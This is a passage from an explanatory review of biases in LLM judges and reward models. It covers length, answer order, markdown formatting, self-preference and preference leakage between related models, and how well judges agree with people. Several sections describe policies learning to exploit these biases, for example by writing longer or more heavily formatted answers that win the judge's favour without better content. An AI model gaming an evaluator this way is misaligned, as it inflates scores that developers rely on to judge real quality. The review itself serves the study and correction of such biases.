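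Dubois and colleagues compared the rankings with those of Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two anonymous models. Removing the effect of length raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The result is more persuasive because Arena voters may also like long answers. If the judge had valued length only as much as the voters did, removing its effect should have made the rankings less alike.

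The correction can also inflate a score. In one stress test by Dubois and colleagues, a set of answers, most of them nearly empty, scored 3.7% without the correction and 25.9% with it. A safeguard reduced the corrected score to 12.2%.

### When the longer answer is better

The AlpacaEval correction can penalize thoroughness, because longer answers often contain more useful information. If a model writes long answers only when a question needs a long explanation, and wins those comparisons because the explanation is good, the fitted φ will include the value of the explanation and the correction will remove it. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that they assume people want answers compared at equal length. The higher correlation with Arena suggests that the correction removed more bias than merit across those 38 models, but it could still be unfair to any one of them.

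Singhal and colleagues' comparison within groups of similar length has the same limitation, because it leaves out any improvement that needs more words. Their longest-of-eight control helps with this by showing that extra length alone improved results little on WebGPT and RLCD, so some of the length-trained policy's gain probably came from better content.

Soumik tested the objection more directly by adding 25 pairs in which the longer answer was complete and the shorter one was cut off. A good judge should call a tie when the extra text adds nothing and prefer the longer answer when the shorter one is missing something. All five judges preferred the complete answer in 88% to 100% of these pairs. They differed on the expanded answers, where Llama 3.3 70B had a length bias of +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly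 preferred the shorter version, at −0.12.

A judge that always chose the longer answer would get every cut-off pair right, so success on those pairs means little for Llama and the two Gemini models. For GPT-4o and Claude, the two tests together are good evidence that they can tell a complete answer from a padded one. However, the result needs replication, because the samples are small and the figures conflict with a summary in the paper, according to which all the judges preferred shorter answers.

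Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, reached a very different conclusion about length. They tested 21 judges, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that human experts had compared. The correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every judge.

The two studies measured different things. Soumik's pairs differ mainly in length, so even a weak preference about length can decide the verdict, while the answers in MT-Bench also differ in quality. Still, the correlations are surprisingly low. In all three of Singhal and colleagues' datasets the preferred answer was usually the longer one, so we might expect some correlation with length even from an accurate judge with no length bias. Norman and colleagues limit their finding to a single pairwise rubric, so it would be risky to treat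 it as proof that length bias has disappeared.

### Swapping the answers

To test for order bias, researchers show a judge the same two answers twice, with the order reversed. One common measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs on which the verdict changes. The other, which Norman and colleagues call position bias, is how far the overall share of wins for the answer shown first is from 50%.

The flip rate and the position bias can differ widely. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders. It chooses the same answer both times on 70 pairs, whichever answer comes first on 20, and whichever comes second on 10. The flip rate is 30%. The answer shown first wins 110 of the 200 comparisons, or 55%, so the position bias is only 0.05. Reversals in opposite directions cancel out in the position bias, although each one is an unreliable verdict.

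Norman and colleagues found position biases ranging from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Newer models were often better, but not always. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a bias of 0.004, while GPT-5.4, released a month later, had a bias of 0.083, nearly twice the 0.045 of the much older GPT-4o. Running a judge repeatedly would not reveal this bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had some of the largest position biases in the study, yet both gave almost the same verdicts each time they judged the same pairs.

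Small judge models can be very unreliable. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), swapping the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs produced inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of pairs for Llama 3 8B, 44.4% for Qwen3 4B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

The direction of the bias can also change with the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used a dataset of summaries, the same model usually favoured the second. Among the pairs where order affected its verdict, it chose whichever answer came second on 273 and whichever came first on 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second on 794 pairs and the first on 1, even though its position bias on MT-Bench was a modest 0.041. Developers therefore can't assume that a judge's order bias on one task will apply to others.

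Soumik found almost no order bias, at most 0.04, in any of his five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, for which Norman and colleagues reported 0.125. His judges compared identical answers and could call a tie, which is easy when the texts are the same. Different answers of similar quality are a harder test. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), order matters most when the quality gap is small.

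Order can also affect judges that score one answer at a time, because a rubric lists its criteria in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings made with a fixed order and with a balanced mix of orders. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge in the study, the top-ranked answer differed between the two rankings for 21% to 38% of prompts.

For self-improvement, order bias is less dangerous than length bias in one respect, because a policy can't learn to have its answers shown first the way it can learn to write longer ones. If a developer randomises the order, most of the bias becomes noise in the labels, which a reward model can partly average out. The noise is likely to be worst when the policy's answers to a prompt are close in quality, as answers sampled from one model often are.

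### Lists, headings and bold type

Format was the largest bias Soumik found. Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown to plain prose with the same content. The table compares his results with those of Norman and colleagues for the same judges.

| Judge | Position bias (Norman and colleagues) | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) | Length bias (Soumik) | Markdown bias (Soumik) |
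|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.008 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.045 | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it might be reasonable. Soumik asked two people to compare 30 of the pairs, and they chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average. Four of the judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs, while GPT-4o chose it in 53%, close to the human rate. The human figure is rough because it comes from only two people, but the gap is large for most of the judges.

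All five judges date from 2024 or 2025, and the result may not hold for newer ones. It also doesn't cover other features of style, such as a confident tone. Tone is harder to isolate, because removing "probably" from a sentence makes it sound more confident but also changes what it claims.

### Correcting the biases

The usual remedy for order bias is to judge each pair in both orders and combine the verdicts, which doubles the number of judge calls. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which this raised a judge's consistency from roughly 60% to 85%. In Soumik's tests on MT-Bench, swapping the order raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human verdicts by 4.7 percentage points, but the gain was not significant after he corrected for the number of tests. Swapping combined with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning raised agreement by 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.5 for Claude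 Sonnet 4. Those gains were significant, but they can't be attributed to swapping alone.

It is also possible to estimate the order effect, as *DIAL* (2026) does by adding a term for display order to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(first answer wins) = σ( r₁ − r₂ + b )

If b is 0.4, the first of two equally good answers wins about 60% of the time, and the fitted model attributes that advantage to order instead of quality. Neither approach corrects for length or format, because these stay the same when an answer changes position.

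Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) proposed a correction for length bias in reward models that needs no retraining, in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*. It estimates the average reward for answers of about the same length and subtracts it from each answer's score. Suppose a long answer scores 2.0 and a short one 1.6, but answers of those lengths average 1.5 and 0.9. The calibrated scores are 0.5 and 0.7, so the short answer is now ahead by 0.2. The full method uses a weighted regression instead of simple averages.

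Across 33 reward models, this length correction raised scores by an average of 3.11 points on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher. A fixed penalty per character raised them by an average of 2.18 points. Results for individual models ranged from a loss of about one point to a gain of about nine. Applying the same method to headings, lists and bold type raised scores by an average of 1.86 points.

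Huang and colleagues also used the calibrated rewards to choose preference pairs for DPO. With one of their reward models, training on the original rewards raised Llama 3 8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 23.91% to 41.82%, while the average answer grew from 1,967 to 2,404 characters. Training on the calibrated rewards raised the win rate to 51.37% and shortened the average answer to 1,867 characters. These gains did not carry over to eight standard benchmarks, where the average score fell from 62.69 to 60.45 with the original rewards and to 61.94 with the calibrated ones.

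The calibration method assumes that true quality does not depend on length. If longer answers in a dataset are better on average, calibration will subtract some of the reward they deserve. Huang and colleagues suggest subtracting only part of the estimated bias in such cases, but a developer then needs other evidence to decide how much to subtract.

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) presents a method for limiting how much a judge's scores move in response to changes that should not affect them, such as reformatting. The method makes small changes of this kind to a set of answers and measures how much the scores move. It then pulls all the scores towards a central value and adds a calibrated amount of random noise. This guarantees that a random change of the tested kind has at most, for example, a 1% chance of moving the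 set of scores by more than a chosen tolerance.

They applied it to four older judges, including GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, on the 500 questions of Arena-Hard-Auto. The adjusted scores had a 61% to 99% correlation with the original rankings. This measures how much of the original ranking survived, not whether that ranking was right.

Suppose two answers score 8 and 6, and the method halves each score's distance from a centre of 5, giving 6.5 and 5.5. If formatting accounted for one point of the original two-point lead, it now accounts for half a point, but the real difference in quality has also halved and the same answer is still ahead. The noise may reverse close rankings, but it is no more likely to favour the better answer. The method usefully prevents people from reading too much into small differences, but it doesn't remove the judge's preference for the wrong features.

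Feuer and colleagues say they make no claim about accuracy. Their guarantee covers an unmeasured bias only if its effect is no larger than the effects they measured. Their experiments measured sensitivity to formatting and how well a judge's overall score followed from its scores on individual criteria, but they did not measure sensitivity to length. The paper gives the tolerance as 0.5 in some places and 0.05 in another, so the strength of the reported guarantee is unclear. Because the guarantee applies only to one fixed set of answers, a developer using it in a training loop would have to measure the judge's sensitivity again whenever the policy's answers changed.

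## Judging experiments: preference for one's own and related models' outputs

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs, or those of its model family, by more than their quality warrants. Unlike biases toward length and formatting, which can help any model that uses them, self-preference depends on which model wrote the answer.

In a self-rewarding loop, the judge sees only its own answers, so raising all their scores by the same amount would do no harm, because their ranking wouldn't change. A judge's preference for its own outputs matters there only if some answers are more typical of the model than others and so gain more from it. The preference matters more when a judge compares its own answers with another model's, or scores a model that has learned from the judge.

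### Recognition and familiarity

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng drew attention to the problem in 2024 with *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. The LLM judges they tested could recognise their own news summaries and tended to prefer them. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) credit the study with establishing a correlation between self-recognition and self-preference. Some researchers took such results as a sign of situational awareness, meaning that a model can identify its own work and adjust its verdict because of it.

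Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured self-preference in eight LLMs and found a significant bias in GPT-4, although nobody had told the judges which texts were their own. They suggest a simpler explanation, that judges favor familiar text, meaning text they would be likely to write themselves. A judge that usually ends its explanations with a summary would then favor the dough answer with the redundant last sentence, whoever wrote it.

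If judges favour only text they recognise as their own, developers can solve the problem by switching to a different judge. But if judges favour familiar text in general, they will also favour text from any model that writes like them, including models trained on their outputs.

### When the judge's own answer is better

A judge that prefers its own answers 80% of the time may be biased, or it may write better answers than its rivals. Early studies used summaries and conversations, where these two explanations are hard to tell apart.

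Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used questions with checkable answers in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders. To measure the judges' accuracy, the researchers kept only the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

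Across the eleven models, accuracy at a task correlated with accuracy at judging it, with coefficients of 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for factual knowledge and 0.90 for programming. Stronger models chose their own answers more often, and the answers they chose were mostly correct. When Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own solution on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, that solution was the correct one 96.6% of the time. Chen, Wei and colleagues use the term "legitimate self-preference" for cases where a model prefers its own answer and that answer is correct.

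Harmful self-preference is how often a judge picks its own answer when that answer is wrong and the other is right. Qwen2.5 72B did so in 86% of such cases on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

These figures are compatible because a strong model is rarely the one that is wrong. Suppose a judge is right and its rival wrong on 96 questions, and the reverse is true on 4. The judge picks its own answer on 94 of the 96 and on 3 of the 4. Its self-preference is legitimate in 94 of the 97 cases where it picks its own answer, or 97%, but it also picks its own answer on 75% of the questions it got wrong.

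The 97% is reassuring for judging a leaderboard, but the other figure matters more for a self-rewarding loop, which can correct only the mistakes that the judge detects.

A high rate of harmful self-preference doesn't show that models favor outputs because they wrote them. A model that wrongly answers 12 may prefer any solution that ends in 12, whichever model wrote it.

### Gold judgments for open-ended questions

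Conversation and translation have no answer key. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, replaced it with a "gold judgment", the majority verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. None of the judges they tested in the main experiments came from those three model families. If δ is the true difference in quality between the judge's answer and its rival's, and b is the judge's extra liking for its own answer, their bias score is

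average of [ σ(δ + b) − σ(δ) ]

In practice, this is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate from the gold judgment.

On AlpacaEval questions, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama 3.1 70B. The gold judgment gave Qwen's answers 54.5%, so Qwen had slightly underrated them. Without that reference, Qwen might have appeared to favour itself, because Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%.

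Small models had higher bias scores than large ones. In comparisons with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 41.7 points and Qwen2.5 14B scored 2.1. But a weak model that picked winners at random would also get a high score. If it should win 8% of its comparisons, random verdicts would give it 50%, a bias score of 42 points without any preference for its own outputs.

The gold judgments also contain errors. Chen, Wang and colleagues asked people to compare two Llama models' answers to 100 instructions. The human and gold win rates for the larger model were close, at 63% and 66%, but the verdicts agreed on only 74% of the pairs. That three-point difference is larger than the bias measured for Qwen2.5 14B, so bias scores that small are weak evidence.

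*Beyond the Surface* also tested whether style contributes to the bias. The researchers had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same style, then repeated the comparisons without DeepSeek-V3 on the gold panel. The bias score of the untuned Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and that of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B from 8.4 to 5.9. These drops support the familiarity explanation, because rewriting removes familiar phrasing and leaves the content mostly intact. But rewriting may also have made clumsy answers more readable. A narrower gap in quality would lower an unreliable judge's bias score even if its preferences stayed the same.

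### Substituting another model's mistake

Roytburg and colleagues designed a control for unreliable judging. They took cases in which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference model's answer. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference, and asked the judge again. Any extra preference for its own answer is the self-preference:

surplus = P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks the substitute)

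Suppose a judge has solved an arithmetic problem incorrectly and gives its own solution a 45% chance of being better than a correct one. When researchers replace its solution with a different model's wrong solution, the judge gives that one a 40% chance. If we used only the judge's own answer, we would measure 45 points of harmful self-preference. With the other model's answer as a control, 40 of those points reflect the judge's difficulty with the problem, and only 5 depend on the judge having written the answer.

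Roytburg and colleagues averaged over all available substitutes and used a paired t-test to check whether chance could explain the surplus. They applied the method to four earlier studies, covering 16 models and 9 datasets. On average, they attribute 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty.

The lay summary of *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* instead describes the 89.6% as the share of reported instances without any sign of true self-preference. The detailed results don't support that reading, because about half of the model-task combinations kept a statistically significant surplus, and some of the surpluses were large.

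| Judge and task | Average probability of choosing its own worse answer | Surplus over the substitute, in points | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, AlpacaEval | 49.8% | −0.2 | 1,476 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval | 39.1% | +6.8 | 2,038 |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | +22.9 | 324 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 | 58 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN) | 49.2% | −17.8 | 59 |

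Qwen2.5 0.5B behaved much like the coin-tossing judge. It had one of the largest bias scores in *Beyond the Surface*, but here it chose its own worse answer half the time and did the same with the substitutes. The larger Qwen models still showed a surplus, even on some tasks with objective answers. The average reduction on MATH500 was 99%, but that combines a 20-point surplus for Qwen2.5 72B with slightly negative results for seven of the eleven judges. The Qwen2.5 72B figure comes from only 20 examples, though, because a strong model makes few mistakes.

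A surplus could also arise because the judge agrees with its own conclusion. To check this, the researchers used only substitutes that had reached the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over the three tasks with checkable answers, Qwen2.5 72B's surplus fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points, but Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 4.4 to 13.5. Something in the wording or reasoning, beyond the final answer, seems to affect these two judges.

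The negative results for news summaries, the setting of the 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues, are the hardest to interpret. In the reproduction, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the substitute summaries to their own. GPT-4's substitutes came from newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, so GPT-4 may have preferred them because they were better. The matching does not rule this out, because two summaries can both be worse than a reference while one is much better than the other. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that their matching is less secure on subjective tasks. The labels for this task also came from GPT-5, which belongs to the same family as both judges. The reproduction weakens the original finding but does not show that GPT-4 is biased against itself.

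The two studies of checkable tasks also differ on whether reasoning helps. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges showed less harmful self-preference when they wrote out a long chain of reasoning before the verdict. In the other study, which used the substitute control, results were inconsistent. Reasoning lowered Qwen2.5 7B's surplus on MMLU from 10.3 points to −4.8 but raised Qwen2.5 14B's on MATH500 from −2.8 to 18.4. The −2.8 figure rests on 28 examples.

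Separating self-preference from poor judging matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If a judge favours its own text, a different judge of similar ability should help. If it can't tell good answers from bad ones on hard questions, an equally able judge will make about as many mistakes, so the developer needs a stronger judge or a reference answer. In a self-rewarding loop, the same model writes and judges the answers, so even if it doesn't favour its own text, it is likely to be least reliable on the questions where its answers most need correcting.

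### Answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, controlled for quality by comparing only answers that two outside judges had rated almost equally. The judges, GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 20 models' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions on a scale from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

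Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally rated ones twice, once in each order, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own both times. For a baseline, they gave the model pairs of answers by other models and counted how often it chose a designated target both times. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs and the designated target in 43.4%, a bias of about 31 percentage points toward itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3% and the target in 42.2%, a bias of about 23 points against itself.

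Overall, eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant bias. This is evidence against the idea that all LLM judges favour their own answers. It also shows that the average bias across judges can be small even when individual judges have strong biases, because biases in opposite directions cancel out.

The results are compatible with those of Roytburg and colleagues. As with length bias, a mild preference has more effect when the answers are about equally good, and the substitute test uses pairs in which one answer is better. Pairs of similar quality are also closer to those a judge is given in training.

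The outside judges' scores, which were used to control for quality, had a rank correlation of only 0.66 with each other. Three human experts sorted 1,000 answers, chosen to be difficult, into groups of equal quality, and their groupings agreed with the automated labels on 79.8% of pairs. That is good agreement for hard cases, but some of LongCat's answers might still have deserved more credit than GPT-5 and Gemini gave them.

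The baseline also doesn't fully remove general preferences for style or length, although Yang and colleagues say it does. A judge that always prefers the longer answer and also writes long answers will usually choose its own. In the baseline, the designated target is the longer answer only about half the time, so subtracting the baseline leaves much of the length preference in place. The method corrects well for judges that change their verdict when the order of the answers changes, but the remaining bias may be a preference for features that the judge's own answers happen to have.

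The researchers had the strongly biased judges choose between the answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of the five choices. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Narrower questions seem to help, though most of the bias remained.

*Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz, 2026) reported a much larger effect. Four LLMs made 8,000 blind comparisons between definitions from five English dictionaries and definitions that the same four LLMs had written. Self-preference reached 73.3 percentage points for one of the models. This gap could reflect quality as well as bias, because a model could write clearer definitions than a dictionary does. Separating the two would require pairs of equal quality or independent human ratings. The judges were also unreliable because they chose whichever definition came first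 65.7% of the time.

### Preference leakage

Developers often train a smaller model on a stronger model's answers and then use the stronger model, or a relative of it, as the judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether this inflates the smaller model's score. They call the stronger model that writes the training answers the data generator and the smaller one the student. The generator and judge can be related in three ways:

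- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, through fine-tuning or training on its outputs.
- They belong to the same model family, such as two versions of GPT.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers then trained student models by fine-tuning separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each set of answers. They started from versions without instruction tuning so that the students wouldn't already have learned another model's style. The three models that generated the training answers then judged the students by comparing their answers on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

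The leakage score measures the percentage by which the win rate each judge gives its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate over Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. Gemini's figure for its own student is also 20% above the average for that student, so the leakage score is 20%.

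For the Mistral students, the score was 23.6% between GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% between Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% between GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students gave similar results for the same pairs, at 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7%. If the win rates are symmetric, a score of 23.6% means that each judge gives its own student a win rate of about 62% and the other judge gives that student about 38%.

Both judges saw the same answers, so a difference in answer quality can't explain the gap. The gap could still reflect a legitimate difference in standards. If GPT-4o gives more weight to thoroughness than Gemini does, and its student has learned to be thorough, GPT-4o will score that student higher without misapplying its own standards. A developer who reports only GPT-4o's win rate would overstate how widely other judges will recognise the improvement.

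The effect was weaker when the models were more distantly related. All figures in the table below are for Mistral students and the pairing of GPT-4o with Gemini.

| Relationship between data generator and judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Generator had learned from the judge, same instructions | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Generator had learned from the judge, new instructions | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
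| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the inheritance experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral on the judge's answers, then trained a fresh copy of Mistral on new answers written by the fine-tuned one. The judge preferred this second-generation student almost as strongly as the first, although it had written none of the second student's training data. Developers may therefore struggle to tell whether a judge is related to a model, particularly when companies don't disclose their training data.

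Leakage also occurred when the generator's answers made up only part of the training data. Li and colleagues tested shares of 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%, and found that leakage rose with the share and that there was no clear safe level. Leakage was lowest on mathematics and higher on programming and writing.

The judges could not reliably identify their own students' answers. Their accuracy ranged from 41% to 53% when they saw one answer at a time and from 30% to 52% when they saw two. But BERT, a small text classifier, correctly identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. The students' answers therefore contained recognisable features from their generators, and the judges favoured those features without being able to identify the source. This fits the familiarity explanation better than the recognition one.

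To find out which features matter, Li and colleagues had Qwen3 8B rewrite the answers to remove surface cues. Changing the style lowered the leakage score between GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, changing the format lowered it to 9.8%, and changing the wording lowered it to 11.2%. More than half of the score remained each time, which may come from the content or from cues that the rewriting missed.

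A separate test with human labels gives better evidence that leakage causes mistakes. Li and colleagues took comparisons that people had judged, each with one answer from a model related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. They measured how often GPT-4 wrongly chose the related model and subtracted how often it wrongly chose the other. The difference was 17.8 points, so the errors favoured the related models. Asking GPT-4 for reasoning reduced the difference to 15.6 points, and calibrating its verdicts on a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3.

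The evidence from real leaderboards is much weaker. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model is the judge, three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher than on a leaderboard based on human votes. A difference that small across three models could easily have other causes.

### Tastes that different families share

The leakage score measures only disagreement between two judges, so the near-zero score for GPT-4o and Llama does not show that they are fair. If both judges give GPT-4o's student a 60% win rate over Llama's student, the score is zero, whether the student deserves that rate or both judges overrate it. GPT-4o and Llama each showed large leakage when paired with Gemini, so they may share preferences that Gemini lacks.

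Common training data could produce such preferences. *Beyond the Surface* reports bias scores of 6.1 and 7.6 points for the standard instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B when they judged each other's answers. When the researchers trained both base models on the same conversations, the scores were 2.1 and 1.1. Each model probably favored its own answers less because the two models' answers and judging criteria had become more alike. The pair therefore looks less biased, but each model may also be a less independent check on the other.

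In Soumik's tests, judges from Google, Anthropic and Meta all preferred markdown far more strongly than people did. A developer who replaced one of these judges with one of the others would therefore keep much of the formatting bias, despite changing model families.

High agreement between judges doesn't show that they are correct either. Roytburg and colleagues measured agreement among the three gold judges from *Beyond the Surface* and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.60 to 0.68, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that agreement could come from shared mistakes, so an audit still needs the outside reference that Chen, Zhu and Zheng call for. Optimisation experiments provide a harder test by training a policy against one judge and scoring the result with judges from other families.

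### What a reward model inherits from its labeller

A reward model trained on a labeller's choices cannot distinguish the labeller's consistent preferences from quality. In the notation of *Beyond the Surface*, the labeller picks an answer with probability σ(δ + b), where δ is the quality difference and b is the bias. A perfectly fitted reward model therefore scores that answer δ + b higher than the alternative. If the labeller prefers answers in its own style 60% of the time when quality is equal, the reward model scores them 0.405 higher, as in the dough example.

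Real reward models don't fit their training data perfectly, so they may miss some of the bias or exaggerate it, as Singhal and colleagues' reward models did with length. They can learn a preference for a style only if they can detect that style in the text, but the success of the BERT classifier suggests that even a small network can detect it.

The preference-training experiment by Li and colleagues comes closest to testing this inheritance. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on human-written answers and sampled two answers to each prompt. GPT-4o and Gemini each labelled the pairs, and the researchers used DPO to train one policy on each set of labels. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for students trained to imitate the judges' answers. If the bias is equal for both judges, a score of 5.2% means each judge gives its own policy a win rate of 52.6%. When the researchers put the generators'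 answers in the prompt as examples instead of training on them, the score was −2.7%.

AI feedback therefore passed on much less of each judge's distinctive behaviour than imitation did. One reason may be that a label only selects between answers the policy already writes, while imitation supplies the judge's own phrasing. But 5.2% probably understates how much the policies inherited. If GPT-4o and Gemini both favour longer answers, their labels train both policies to write longer answers, and this shared effect cancels out of the score. The experiment also used only one round of training, so it doesn't show what happens when a loop applies the same preferences repeatedly.

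DPO has no separate reward model, so the result isn't a direct test of one. A direct test could be to train two reward models from the same starting point on the same answer pairs, one with GPT-4o's labels and the other with Gemini's. If each sided with its labeller on new pairs that people had rated as equal, the labels would have to be the cause.

Training a reward model on human ratings avoids this source of bias, although judges related to the policies can still affect the evaluation. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) trained three small reward models on human ratings of 1,920 pieces of writing feedback. They used these to improve policies based on Gemma, Llama and Qwen, then had larger models from the same three families compare the results. Requiring a majority of the three judges limits the effect of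 any one family's preference. Stahl and colleagues also asked people to evaluate the feedback. The reward models' scores correlated at 0.43 with these people's ratings of overall constructiveness, compared with 0.38 for a group of LLM judges.

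## Meta-evaluation: how reliable judges and reward models prove when tested

Meta-evaluation tests the judge or reward model itself. Researchers compare its verdicts with human labels or verified answers, rerun it to see whether its verdicts change, or use it in training and measure what the policy learns.

Much of the confidence in LLM judges comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Six chatbots answered the 80 two-part questions of MT-Bench. GPT-4 compared the answers in pairs, as did 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes. On the first part of each question, GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen person 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

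A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other if it makes fewer random errors than they do. Suppose each person picks the better of two answers 90% of the time and makes mistakes independently. Two people then agree in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases, but a judge that always picks the better answer agrees with each of them in 90%. So the rate at which people agree with each other isn't an upper limit for a judge. Exceeding that rate doesn't prove that the judge is right, because a bias it shares with many people, such as a preference for long answers, also raises its agreement with them.

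The 85% agreement rate excludes ties, including cases where GPT-4's verdict changed when the answers swapped places. This removed about a third of the votes. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. Agreement also rose with the gap between the chatbots, from about 70% for closely matched pairs to almost 100% for the most unequal. The 70% figure is more relevant to self-improvement loops, which usually compare a model with a slightly changed version of itself.

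The same researchers found that a model's MT-Bench score can rise sharply with little gain in knowledge. When they fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on about 3,000 selected conversations, GPT-4's average score for its answers rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10. Fine-tuning on a far larger set gave 6.00. Accuracy on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, rose from 35.2% to only 37.3% with the small set, but to 47.1% with the large one. They concluded that a little data can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 rates highly.

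### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who assign verdicts at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if both raters kept their own mix of verdicts but assigned them at random.

Suppose a judge and a human each accept 82.4% of answers. By chance, both would accept 67.9% and both would reject 3.1%, so they would agree on 71%. If they actually agree on 85%, κ = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.48. Their agreement is only about halfway between chance and perfect, although 85% sounds much better.

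Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026, then calculated kappa for each judge. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, although it agreed with people on 84.9% of comparisons. For every judge, the raw agreement percentage was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa multiplied by 100. They argue that raw agreement badly overstates how well judges tell good answers from bad ones.

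That argument is right that correcting for chance lowers the score, but the correction is too small to explain the whole gap. They put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, which would turn 85% agreement into a kappa of 0.78. Ties probably explain much of the rest, because their percentage leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while kappa seems to include them. In the 2023 figures for GPT-4, agreement without ties is 85% and chance agreement is 50%, which gives a kappa of 0.70. Including ties lowers agreement to 66% and chance agreement to 33%, which gives a kappa of 0.49.

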